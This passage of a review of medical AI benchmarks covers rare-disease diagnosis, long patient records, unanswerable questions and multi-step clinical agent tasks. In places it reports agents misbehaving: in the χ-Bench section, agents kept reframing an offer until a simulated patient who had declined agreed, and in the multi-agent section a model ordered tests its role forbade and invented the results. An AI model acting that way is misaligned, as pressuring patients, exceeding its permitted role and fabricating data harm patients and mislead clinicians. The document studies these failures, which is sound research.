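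| MIMIC-IV-Rare, Boston discharge summaries | 1,875 | 29% |

DeepRare's results in the three Xinhua rows differ by up to 24 points, even though all the cases come from the same hospital. DeepRare outperformed physicians on the group where it did best, but nobody has measured physicians on the other two. DeepRare may also have an advantage on the hospital's full test set because its case bank includes 4,845 earlier Xinhua patients.

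The low score on the Boston records is harder to interpret. These records are the closest of the sets to ordinary hospital text, and Zhao and colleagues point out that they include surgical complications and incomplete notes. But someone with a rare disease can go into hospital for an unrelated reason, and the summary may then contain little about the disease the system is supposed to name.

Adding DNA data raised DeepRare's accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% at Xinhua and from 33.3% to 63.6% in Hunan. Exomiser, given the same DNA data, scored 55.9% and 58.0%. Three specialists examined 200 cases that DeepRare had got wrong without DNA data. In 38.5% of them, it had chosen a disease with nearly the same outward signs as the right one, so better reasoning about those signs might not have helped. In another 41%, it had given too much weight to a vague finding or too little to an informative one.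 Only 2.5% were due to factual mistakes in the reasoning.

GPT-4o's average top-1 accuracy on five public datasets rose from 26% when used alone to 55% inside DeepRare, the system built around it. This strongly supports the set-up view, provided that DeepRare's tools retrieve general knowledge about diseases and not information about the test patients themselves.

### Do published cases make rare diseases look easier?

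Most of these test cases come from published reports, and a model may have been trained on the same reports. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated 18 of the 19 results in their review at high risk of this leakage. One model they describe, MINT, got 47.6% of cases right when the disease was in its training set and 7.0% when it was not. This shows how much training on a disease matters, though it doesn't prove that the model had memorised individual patients.

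Leakage probably has only a modest effect on general models' accuracy when cases are written as lists of HPO terms, because these lists leave out most of the wording that a model might recognise. Chimirri and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4o had seen some of their source reports, but it still put the wrong disease first, or none, for four patients in five. If leakage raised its score, its true accuracy is even lower.

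Conventional tools have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues built a simple program that compares a patient's findings with disease profiles. It got 25.6% of the rarer cases right after they removed profile entries based only on that patient's own report, and accuracy fell to 5.2% under a stricter version of this check. Exomiser uses similar profiles, so some of its lead over o1-preview in Reese's test may come from overlap between the profiles and the test cases.

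An agent with a search tool can also look up the answer during the test. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepRare scored 39.5% on the LIRICAL cases without its bank of solved cases and 51.6% to 56.0% with it. Zhao's team had removed exact copies of the test patients from the bank, but it could still contain their relatives or other patients from the same papers.

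Nguyen, Gray and colleagues built liteOdyssey, a system that gives a single model medical databases and a detailed written procedure for using them. To develop the procedure, they ran a model on 50 cases, had a second model find where the reasoning went wrong, and let clinicians decide which corrections to keep. In June 2026 they reported that GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 26.5% of 1,243 published cases when working alone and in 59.3% with liteOdyssey. The gain was almost the same for diseases that weren't used to develop the procedure, so liteOdyssey passes the main test for a repair under the set-up view.

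The team then tested the approach on 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people still undiagnosed after ordinary medical work-ups. GPT-5.3 alone ranked the right disease first for 16.7% of them, and liteOdyssey, adapted with 50 of these cases, raised this to 20.4%. The tools therefore added less than 4 percentage points, compared with 33 on published cases.

Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. These patients are unusually difficult to diagnose, because other doctors had already failed and their symptoms are often atypical. Their cases were also absent from the public benchmarks, whereas a PubMed search on a benchmark case could return the report it was taken from. The largest benchmark gain, from 10.7% to 60.7% accuracy on new or poorly indexed diseases, fits this second explanation. A doctor may properly look up a newly described disease,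 but finding the same patient's case report is not a diagnosis. Rerunning the benchmark with each patient's source paper blocked would show how much of the gain depends on finding that paper.

Physicians also graded the lists for a sample of the network's cases, without knowing which system had produced each one. They judged that liteOdyssey's list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close for 41% of patients, compared with 35% for the model alone. By the same standard, o1 had reached 67% to 82% on the randomly chosen emergency patients in Boston. GPT-5.3 is newer than o1, so the gap is probably due to the network's cases being harder to diagnose.

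Published cases can look easier even without leakage. Authors usually write a report once they know the diagnosis, so they know which findings matter. Jiang and colleagues warn that such descriptions may be more detailed than the information a doctor would have at the first visit, and Zhao and colleagues describe cases from the literature as typical and well documented. RareArena, a very large set built from case reports in PubMed Central, partly addresses this with two separate tasks. In one, the model has to recognise a rare disease before the confirming test results are back, and in the other it has those results.

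A family doctor's first difficulty is often recognising that a disease might be rare, and most of the tests skip this step. Chimirri and colleagues, for example, told the models in every prompt that the patient had a genetic disease. To address this, *RareLens* (2026), a project to support rare-disease care from screening to treatment, tests on 42,836 cases of rare disease and 114,689 of other illnesses, so researchers can measure false alarms. Rare diseases make up 27% of these cases, whereas Reese and colleagues estimate that 3.5% to 8% of the population has one. A larger proportion of the warnings would therefore be wrong in general practice.

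## Does accuracy hold when the patient record is long?

Many rare-disease tests describe a patient in a few lines, but a hospital record can fill thousands of pages. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built a test from the records of 68 adults admitted to hospital at Stanford, each with at least 100 notes already on file. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319.

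A longitudinal record follows a patient over time. Many people write its notes, for different purposes, and nobody edits the whole. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one, so an old finding can reappear under many newer dates. A suspected diagnosis stays in the early notes after a later test has ruled it out, and each admission adds another drug list. When Cahoon and colleagues reduced the notes to dated facts and removed the repeats, the text shrank to about a third of its length.

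### How length can lower accuracy

The most basic problem is that a record can be longer than the model's context window. Software then has to leave some of it out, usually the oldest notes, and the model's input may not indicate that anything is missing.

Text that fits can still cause trouble. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose, as a simplification, that one relevant token has a score of *s* and that *n* irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

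$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

With *s* = 8, the relevant token gets 75% of the weight when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 3% when there are 100,000. Real models compute many sets of weights and can learn to score relevant text much higher, so the formula explains why extra text might reduce accuracy but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

The position of a fact can matter too. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models had trouble using facts from the middle of a long text. When a record is sorted by date and the question comes at the end, an old finding may be very far from it.

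A model can also find the right kind of passage and still make an error because the passage is out of date.

### A question with two right answers

One patient in the study by Akinrele and colleagues was in hospital from 13 to 16 December with a tube draining a kidney. Doctors withheld the blood thinner warfarin because the tube site could bleed. According to an entry dated 19 December, from a later admission, the patient had restarted warfarin.

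Suppose a doctor asks whether this patient takes warfarin. The right answer is no on 14 December and yes on 20 December. A model that reads only the newest notes will get the current answer right but can't explain why the drug was stopped. A search tool that looks for passages about warfarin could return either entry, since both are equally on topic. One search tool in the study used a list of extracted facts that included "Coumadin is temporarily held because of bleeding risk from the tube" (Coumadin is a brand of warfarin). Anyone who reads that sentence on 20 December without its date will conclude that the patient is off the drug, and might prescribe a second blood thinner.

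To answer reliably, a system has to find every mention of warfarin, order the mentions by when the events happened, and recognise that the restart cancels the earlier decision. Ordering them by the date of the note can give the wrong answer, because if a doctor copies the old plan into a note on 20 December, the outdated statement will have the newest date in the record.

### Choosing what the model reads

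In October 2026, Akinrele and colleagues compared five context strategies, or ways of choosing the text that a model sees, using 1,000 questions from *MedLoCoMo* (2026). This benchmark turns the hospital records of 100 patients into synthetic doctor-patient conversations, one for each admission. The average patient has about 30 admissions.

"Full" gives the model the whole history, or as much of it as fits in the context window. "Recent" gives it the latest admissions. "Episodic" retrieves the passages of conversation closest in meaning to the question, "Semantic" retrieves one-line facts that another model extracted beforehand, and "Hybrid" retrieves both. All except Full had a limit of 7,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 714 questions answerable from the record.

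| Model | Window (tokens) | Full | Recent | Episodic | Semantic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 32,000 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 7.0 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 128,000 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 64.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128,000 | 52.1 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 54.1 |
| Mean | | 44.8 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 50.2 | 63.1 |

On average, Hybrid beat Full by 18 points, but most of that gap comes from Mistral. Given the full history, Mistral returned a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions, and the team counted the failures as wrong. For the two models with large context windows, Hybrid led by about 2 points.

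Much of Qwen's 9-point gap is probably due to missing text. The team estimated the average history at about 35,000 tokens, slightly more than Qwen's window, whereas *MedLoCoMo* gives about 74,500 for the same kind of timeline. If the higher count is closer, Qwen received less than half of a typical history. The results are therefore weak evidence that irrelevant text confuses models, but better evidence that a few well-chosen pages can replace the whole record, at least for small models like these.

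The team also sorted the questions by how many admissions back the evidence was. With the Recent strategy, Qwen's accuracy fell from 83.8% when the evidence was at most two admissions back to 36.1% when it was at least 21 back. The other three models' accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points. At the longest distance, Hybrid still reached 61.1% with Qwen, 59.6% with GLM-4 and 50.3% with Llama, and Episodic reached 62.8% with Mistral.

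The Recent strategy was bound to do badly on questions about old evidence, because 7,000 tokens hold only about six average admissions. The models still got between 32% and 54% of those questions right, possibly because later admissions repeated some of the facts. Some answers are also easy to guess. One example question in the study is why the doctors withheld warfarin after the tube went in, and most medical students would answer "bleeding" without reading the record. Such guesses presumably account for some of the accuracy under every strategy.

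Accuracy also fell with distance under Episodic, which can retrieve old passages as easily as new ones. For three of the four models, one standard deviation of extra distance cut the odds of a right answer by 15% to 18%. The fall was significantly steeper under Recent than under Episodic only for Llama. The group with the nearest evidence may have been too small to show more such differences, since it appears from its percentages to have had 37 questions.

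### The full record against retrieved passages

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) asked the same questions about real notes while giving the model all of a patient's notes, only the notes that contained the answer, or whatever a search tool retrieved. The tool searched by both keyword and meaning, then sorted the results by date. The table covers one set of questions about discharge summaries, for patients whose notes exceeded 8,000 tokens. An LLM scored the answers for correctness, out of 100.

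| Model | All notes | Relevant notes only | Retrieval, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.5 | 74.2 | 60.4 to 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 72.4 | 58.1 to 72.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 59.9 to 70.9 |

Giving Qwen2.5 32B only the relevant notes, rather than all of them, raised its score by almost 12 points, as the set-up view predicts. But it still fell 26 points short of a perfect score, so the extra text explains about a third of its shortfall with all the notes. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored slightly higher with all the notes than with only the relevant ones.

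The paper concludes that retrieval beats giving the model the full record, which was true of the best of the six retrieval versions the team tried, but the worst version did worse than the full record with all three models. A hospital that picks a version before seeing the scores could easily end up with a bad one. The best version found a matching passage and then gave the model the whole note around it.

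Retrieval did worst on questions about change over time. The team used Gemini 3 Flash to sort 185 questions by type. On the 41 about the order of events or differences between visits, the full record gave the better answer 22 times and retrieval 15 times. On the 47 about matters such as discharge instructions or a patient's mental state, retrieval was better by 29 to 13. The 22 to 15 margin could be chance, but when the researchers reviewed a separate set of difficult cases by hand, the full record was again better on change over time, by 7 to 3. A plausible reason is that a search tool picks passages one at a time for their resemblance to the question, and the entry that makes an old fact obsolete may not resemble the question much.

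### Longer records or harder patients?

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,664 questions about 183 people who had had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models read each record whole, and the records ran from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. To study the effect of length, the team split the questions into four equal groups by record length.

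| Model | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-Poro-2 70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |

The best models' accuracy barely declined on longer records. Llama 3.1 dropped 2.6 points, which could be chance with roughly 416 questions in each quarter. Llama-Poro-2, a model specialised in Finnish, collapsed because the longest records didn't fit in its 8,192-token window. The cause is missing text, although on a graph the drop would look like a sudden breakdown in reasoning. A larger window might well fix it.

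Saukkoriipi's team warns that the four groups contain different patients and a different mix of questions, so length alone can't explain the declines. Someone with a long record has usually had more treatment, more relapses and more chances for one note to contradict another. The study may also understate the effect of length, because the hospital authority had already cut the records down to information relevant to breast cancer, which removed much of the clutter that makes length a problem. The team also dropped about one in eight questions because its oncologist had answered them differently on a second reading two months later, and these were probably among the hardest.

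A controlled experiment would keep the case fixed and change only the length. Researchers would start with a short record and an answer that physicians had checked, then add irrelevant notes in steps, for example up to 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The question, the evidence and the answer key would stay the same. If *a*ᵢ(*L*) is the accuracy on case *i* over repeated runs with *L* tokens of padding, the average loss caused by length is

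$$D(L)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_i(0)-a_i(L)\right]$$

Comparing each case with and without padding controls for its difficulty. The padding would have to look like real notes, and physicians would have to confirm that it didn't change the correct answer. Moving the evidence to different places in the record would separate the effect of position from that of length. Replacing some of the padding with outdated drug lists of the same length could show how much this outdated information reduces accuracy compared with irrelevant text.

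AlMannaa and colleagues came close to this design by asking the same questions with and without the patient's other notes. But those other notes evidently contained useful information, which may hide part of the harm done by their length. When the team removed only the notes containing the answer, one model's correctness score on the discharge summaries was 27, compared with 3 when it had no notes at all.

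### When more text helps

In *CliCARE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that longer inputs generally gave better results when their system summarised a cancer patient's whole history and recommended what to do next. They ran Qwen3 8B with input limits of 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 tokens and compared the outputs in pairs. On records from a Chinese cancer hospital, the 20,000-token version won 50% of its comparisons with the 2,000-token version. Against the 8,000-token version it won 36% and lost 30%, and the rest were presumably ties.

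This result conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Even the longest third of the hospital's records averaged only about 9,400 tokens, so a 2,000-token limit removed most of a typical history, while raising the limit from 8,000 to 20,000 would have left many patients' inputs nearly unchanged. The experiment shows that cutting needed text does harm, but it doesn't rule out that unneeded text does harm too.

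Li's team also compared shorter and longer records in the full system, which first arranges each patient's history as a timeline and matches it to treatment guidelines. Summaries by Qwen3 8B scored 3.23 out of 5 on the shortest third of the hospital's records and 2.98 on the longest third. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.98 and 4.99, respectively. Because Gemini's scores were near the maximum, the test could hardly have detected a benefit from longer records, but it would have shown a large loss.

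### Windows of a million tokens

Some models have context windows of about a million tokens, which is enough for most patients' notes but not all. In the Stanford benchmark, one answer depended on a note more than seven million tokens before the question. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. They measured recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

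With its context window filled with the most recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 0.78, but still left out more than a fifth of the expected facts. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B reached about 0.74, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and GPT-5.4 0.72. The models invented facts less often than they omitted them. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of what they wrote.

Part of the shortfall arises because doctors disagree about how much an answer should include. Physicians approved alternative reference answers for 87 of the questions, and scoring each response against the reference it matched best raised recall by 0.12 on average. Other omissions could affect care. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed episodes from December 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions when the enzyme test for pancreatitis was normal. A doctor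 who saw only the confirmed episodes might be too quick to diagnose another one.

When the oldest evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by an average of 0.16 for models using their full context windows and 0.25 for models limited to 180,000 tokens. Recall did not fall significantly with retrieval. Some of the nine models have much smaller windows than others, so the 0.16 drop comes partly from text that models never received and partly from text that they received but overlooked.

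A model can miss information that is in its context window. When asked about a patient's latest urinary infection, Claude Opus 4.7 confused separate admissions and missed the culture report identifying the bacterium, although the report was in its window. It found the report when a search tool gave it only the 50 best-matching passages. Across the models, this kind of retrieval performed as well as or better than a full window and used 69% fewer tokens. For Claude Opus 4.7, it would cut the cost of running the benchmark by about 86%.

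Recall was lower on questions whose evidence was scattered across several hospital visits than on questions about one visit. The gap was 0.12 with full context windows, 0.13 with retrieval by meaning, and 0.20 for agents that searched the notes by keyword over several steps.

*MedLoCoMo* separates the effect of length from that of scattered evidence more cleanly, because it uses the same patient histories for questions about one admission and questions about several. The longest history is about 157,000 tokens, so every history fit in GPT-5.1's 400,000-token window without being cut. GPT-5.1 answered 88.4% of the questions correctly when the answer lay in one admission and 39.9% when it required several. Length alone can't explain this gap. The questions about several admissions also ask for counts, comparisons and trends, which are harder tasks in any text, and a reader who knows medicine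 well can guess some of the answers about a single admission.

A third benchmark suggests that finding facts and using them are different problems. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains event histories for 335 patients, with about 20 hospital stays each and 45 medical events per stay. Recent models used explicit dates well but had difficulty inferring timing. Retrieval and memory tools helped them look up facts, but the quality of their decisions depended mainly on their immediate context. A hospital that tests its search tool only on factual questions may therefore overestimate how much the tool will help with treatment.

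### Questions the record cannot answer

Doctors sometimes ask about things that a record doesn't contain. The AI should say so, but this is difficult with a long record, which nearly always contains something similar. If a doctor asks which antibiotic a patient took for pneumonia and the patient never had pneumonia, the notes may still list antibiotics for three other infections. Retrieval is weak here too, because a search tool returns the closest passages whether or not they answer the question.

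A third of the questions in *MedLoCoMo* are deliberately unanswerable. Given the full patient history, GPT-5.1 correctly declined to answer 90.2% of them, Qwen3.5 27B declined 92.3%, and Gemma 3 27B declined 53.0%. Lingshu 32B, a medical model similar in size to Qwen and Gemma, declined none.

These figures mean little without the accuracy on answerable questions, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. Qwen3.5 27B, the best at declining unanswerable questions, correctly answered only 31.3% of the answerable questions about several admissions. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B correctly answered 44.6% of them but declined only 38.8% of the unanswerable ones. The larger model may have declined too many answerable questions, though it could also have given more wrong answers.

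The small models in the October study did much worse. On average, the four handled between 14.8% (with the full history) and 33.5% (with extracted facts) of unanswerable questions correctly. Mistral reached 62.2% with extracted facts, but no other model got above 34% with any strategy. Given extracted facts, Qwen3 8B answered all 143 unanswerable questions about several admissions as if the record supported an answer. Compared with the full history, the Hybrid strategy raised the average by 16 percentage points on unanswerable questions and 18 on answerable ones, but the models still mishandled more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

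Stronger systems also give definite answers too often. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audit cases, such as checking whether a hospital had followed a protocol. The possible verdicts were yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. A hospital could respond to the third verdict by looking for the missing data and to the fourth by asking a specialist. The best system reached the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. For all 16 systems, the rate of definite answers on cases they should have deferred was higher than the rate of deferrals on cases they could have settled.

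## Does accuracy hold through tasks with many steps?

Finding the right facts in a record is often only the start of a task. To adjust a patient's treatment, an agent may have to look up the current dose, judge whether it is enough, order a new one, refer the patient to a specialist and write a plan. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, so an agent that rarely errs on a single step may still fail many tasks.

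### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *s*, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance that it completes the whole task without an error is

$$P=s^{n}$$

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 27 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 86% | 44% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

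The middle column corresponds to PhysicianBench, where tasks average 27 tool calls. The best model completed 46% of the tasks, which implies about 97% accuracy per step under the formula. Completing 95% of the tasks would require 99.8% accuracy per step.

The 97% is only a rough guide, because it depends on what counts as a step. The best model actually made 42 calls per task, which gives 98% per call. Each task also has about seven graded checkpoints, which gives 89% per checkpoint. Extra calls don't always add risk either, since an agent that searches the record more thoroughly makes more calls and may be less likely to miss something.

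The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they aren't. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent catches a fraction *r* of its errors in time, its effective accuracy per step rises to

$$s+(1-s)\,r$$

An agent with 97% accuracy per step that repairs half its errors has an effective accuracy of 98.5%, which raises its success rate on 27-step tasks from 44% to 66%. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents recover from errors. In that study, one model reviewed the work of another, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 601 tasks in a simulated hospital record. The reviewing model found interface errors, such as clicking the wrong control, in 156 tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash still earned full credit on 53 of those. In one, it clicked the notes field when it meant to save a vaccine order, saw that the form was still open, and then clicked the right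 button.

An early error can also cause later ones. If an agent never finds a kidney test, the dose, the order and the note may all be wrong. Failed steps therefore bunch together in some tasks, which leaves more tasks with no failed steps. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work such as insurance appeals, shows how large this effect can be. Its 135 tasks have 1,698 checks, or about 12.6 per task. The highest pass rate on individual checks was 82.8%. If failures were independent, an agent with that rate would complete only about 9% of the tasks. The agent that completed the most tasks, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3%.

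### Real consultations in a simulated record

Liu and colleagues published PhysicianBench in May 2026. It has 100 tasks from 21 specialties and 670 checkpoints. Liu and colleagues show a sample task on the project's website. A patient with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little cortisol, reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure and asks whether the current dose of hydrocortisone is enough. The task has six checkpoints:

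- retrieve the cause of the disease, the current doses, the hormone tests and the recent blood pressure readings
- recognise that 15 mg a day is at the low end of the usual range and could explain the symptoms
- propose specific new morning and evening doses
- create a referral to cardiology
- say what to do if the new dose doesn't help
- write a complete plan that contains no unsafe advice

A program checks that the referral exists in the record, and another model judges the reasoning and the written plan. An agent fails the task if it leaves out the backup plan, even if it does everything else well. In the recorded attempt on the website, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

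The team ran twelve models three times on every task. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

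GPT-5.5's scores imply that it completed 28 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two runs, 13 in one and 38 in none, so it solved 62 tasks at least once. The published pass@3 is lower, at 57.4%, apparently because it was calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is each task's success rate estimated from only three runs.

Clinical reasoning accounts for about half of all failed checkpoints, averaged over the models. Carrying out actions and writing documents account for just under a fifth each, and finding data for an eighth. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, but a type of checkpoint can account for many failures simply because it is common. In the adrenal task, for example, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning. The share of reasoning checkpoints that each model failed would be better evidence.

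In the detailed comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither model often reached a wrong conclusion. Most reasoning failures were incomplete answers that lacked a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action failed, the agent had usually written the correct action in its note but never created the order. Many documentation failures followed from an earlier error.

GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it was more thorough and stayed closer to the record. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, said one patient wasn't taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls on the tasks where it did better. Thoroughness isn't enough, though, since Kimi-K2.6 made just as many calls and completed far fewer tasks.

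Treatment planning was the hardest kind of task. Excluding GPT-5.5, the best score on it was 23.5%, compared with 43.6% on diagnosis and interpreting results. The Boston emergency-room study did not test treatment planning.

### Insurance and care-management work

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the paperwork around care. American insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. In 25 of the tasks, the agent works for the doctor and prepares the request. In another 25, it works for the insurer and reviews a request, such as one for genetic sequencing in a patient who may have hereditary breast cancer. In the last 25, it acts as a nurse who contacts a patient, carries out assessments and writes a care plan.

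The agent works in a simulator with 20 healthcare applications and 87 tools, and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. People who worked through the tasks by hand needed 21 steps on average. Some steps are conversations with a simulated patient or doctor. After submitting a form or passing a case on, the agent can't go back and change it, so it has fewer chances to repair an error than the recovery formula assumes.

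A program checks the final state of the simulated records, a model grades the written work, and the agent scores 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. The team tested 30 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and manages what it reads. The table shows the scores of the four best combinations as percentages, with pass@1 for each kind of work.

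| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass^3 | Requesting approval | Reviewing requests | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 28.0 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 41.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 26.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 24.4 | 10.7 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20.9 | 9.3 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |

With only 75 tasks, the 95% interval for the top score runs from about 20% to 37%, so the order of these four is uncertain. The differences between kinds of work are clearer. GPT-5.5 was the best at requesting approval but almost never completed a care-management task. Pass rates fell much further when an agent had to do all the tasks of one kind in a single session, which the next section covers. Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 has since set a higher record, according to backlist's *Claude Code sets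 a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record*.

The team also sorted all 5,886 failed attempts by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or protocol judgement | 35.4% |
| A required final action never taken | 23.3% |
| Stuck, timed out, stopped early or refused | 15.6% |
| Misread a written policy | 13.2% |
| Faulty tool calls | 10.7% |
| Fault in the harness | 1.0% |
| Invented facts | 0.8% |

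These shares cover all 30 combinations, many of them weak, so the mix of failures may differ for the best agents. Nearly half of the attempts in the "stuck" row ran out of time after 30 minutes. A longer limit might let some of them succeed, but these timeouts make up only about 7% of all failures.

In 337 attempts, the simulated patient declined to join a care programme and the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient said yes. This kind of failure is more serious than its share suggests. The pressure on the patient moved the task forward, and Chen, Metelski and colleagues conclude that completing a workflow is not an adequate test of safety.

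In another experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent prepared requests and a second reviewed them for the insurer. The first agent alone had completed 30.4% of the 23 cases, but the pair completed none. Multiplying 30.4% by GPT-5.5's 32% success rate as a reviewer gives about two expected successes, so getting none could be partly bad luck. But in 18 cases the pair never finished the medical director's decision, which suggests a breakdown at one stage more than an accumulation of small errors.

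### Single actions and whole workflows

Agents did much better on MedAgentBench, where most tasks take a single step, than on PhysicianBench. Qiao and colleagues put the tasks from both into one simulated hospital record, which agents operate through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and reported the results in November 2026. Among the models tested on every task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate on MedAgentBench, at 87.0%, and three models tied for the highest on PhysicianBench, at 3.0%.

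This 3.0% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 46.3%, so it doesn't show that agents have got worse. Qiao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5, and the agents in Liu's experiment requested data directly through tools. An agent using a screen has to find the right page, scroll, and remember which filters are still on. Qiao and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 100 actions, counting every click and text entry separately, which is a tighter limit than the 100 rounds of tool calls that Liu's team allowed. Kimi-K2.6 completed 17.0% of the PhysicianBench tasks with tools, while the newer Kimi K3 completed 3.0% through the screen. The interface probably explains much of that gap.

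However, the effect of the interface varies. When Qiao and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash the same 601 tasks in both forms, its average score was 20 to 26 points lower through the screen, but its score on MedAgentBench alone was 27 points higher through the screen.

Some newer and more expensive models were tested on only a tenth of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra, the best of them, completed all of its 30 MedAgentBench tasks but only one of its ten PhysicianBench tasks. With ten tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40%, which is too wide to tell us much about how GPT-6.1 Terra compares with GPT-5.5. The results still show that a model can be excellent at single actions and fail most workflows.

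Compounding alone can't explain this. By the formula, an agent that never fails a single action should never fail a series of them. Even at 87% per step, seven steps in a row would succeed 38% of the time, far more often than 3%. The steps in PhysicianBench must be individually harder. Fetching the latest magnesium result has one right answer, whereas one PhysicianBench case requires the agent to assess a patient's kidneys, choose an antibiotic for a drug-resistant infection and document that it is safe before chemotherapy. The two tests differ in the difficulty of the judgements and the strictness of the grading as well as in length.

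*ClinEnv* (2026) compares shorter and longer cases within one test. Its agents manage a hospital admission in stages, gathering information and committing to diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Every model scored lower on admissions with at least three stages than on the full set. GPT-5.4 scored 0.235 on these longer admissions and 0.306 on the full set. As with long records, sicker patients may explain part of the drop, but the interface and scoring were the same.

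### When the best parts make a worse whole

If long tasks fail because one model is weak at some of the steps, a natural remedy is to give each step to the model that does it best. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the same 2,400 abdominal cases as Hager's team. They divided diagnosis into three steps: ordering tests, reading laboratory values, and naming the disease. They used half the cases to find the best of eight models for each step and the other half to test the combination.

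In the team of winners, GPT-4o ordered the tests, GPT-4.1 read the values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. This team was right in 67.7% of the test cases, compared with 75.6% for the best single model. The best of the other teams reached 77.4%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash ordering and reading the tests and GPT-4o making the diagnosis.

According to the error analysis, the failure came from the handover between agents. In 84 of 1,190 cases, GPT-4o stopped ordering tests before it had essential information, often a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and made up the results, a more dangerous error than the original omission. The team of winners invented test results in 165 cases, and the best team did so in 5.

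"Paradox" is too strong a word, though. The researchers chose GPT-4o for its ratio of coverage to tests, which is the share of recommended kinds of test it ordered divided by the number of tests it ordered per patient. An agent can raise this ratio by ordering fewer tests. Across all the systems, the ratio had no relationship with diagnostic accuracy (rank correlation −0.06). GPT-4o was therefore the most efficient at ordering tests, but not necessarily the best at supplying what a diagnosis requires.

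The comparison also somewhat favors the best team, because the researchers identified it from its results on the test cases. But the team of winners beat only two of the 25 other teams, so its poor showing doesn't depend on comparing it with the best one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may invent results less often. Invented facts caused under 1% of the failures in χ-Bench, although agents did very different work in that test.

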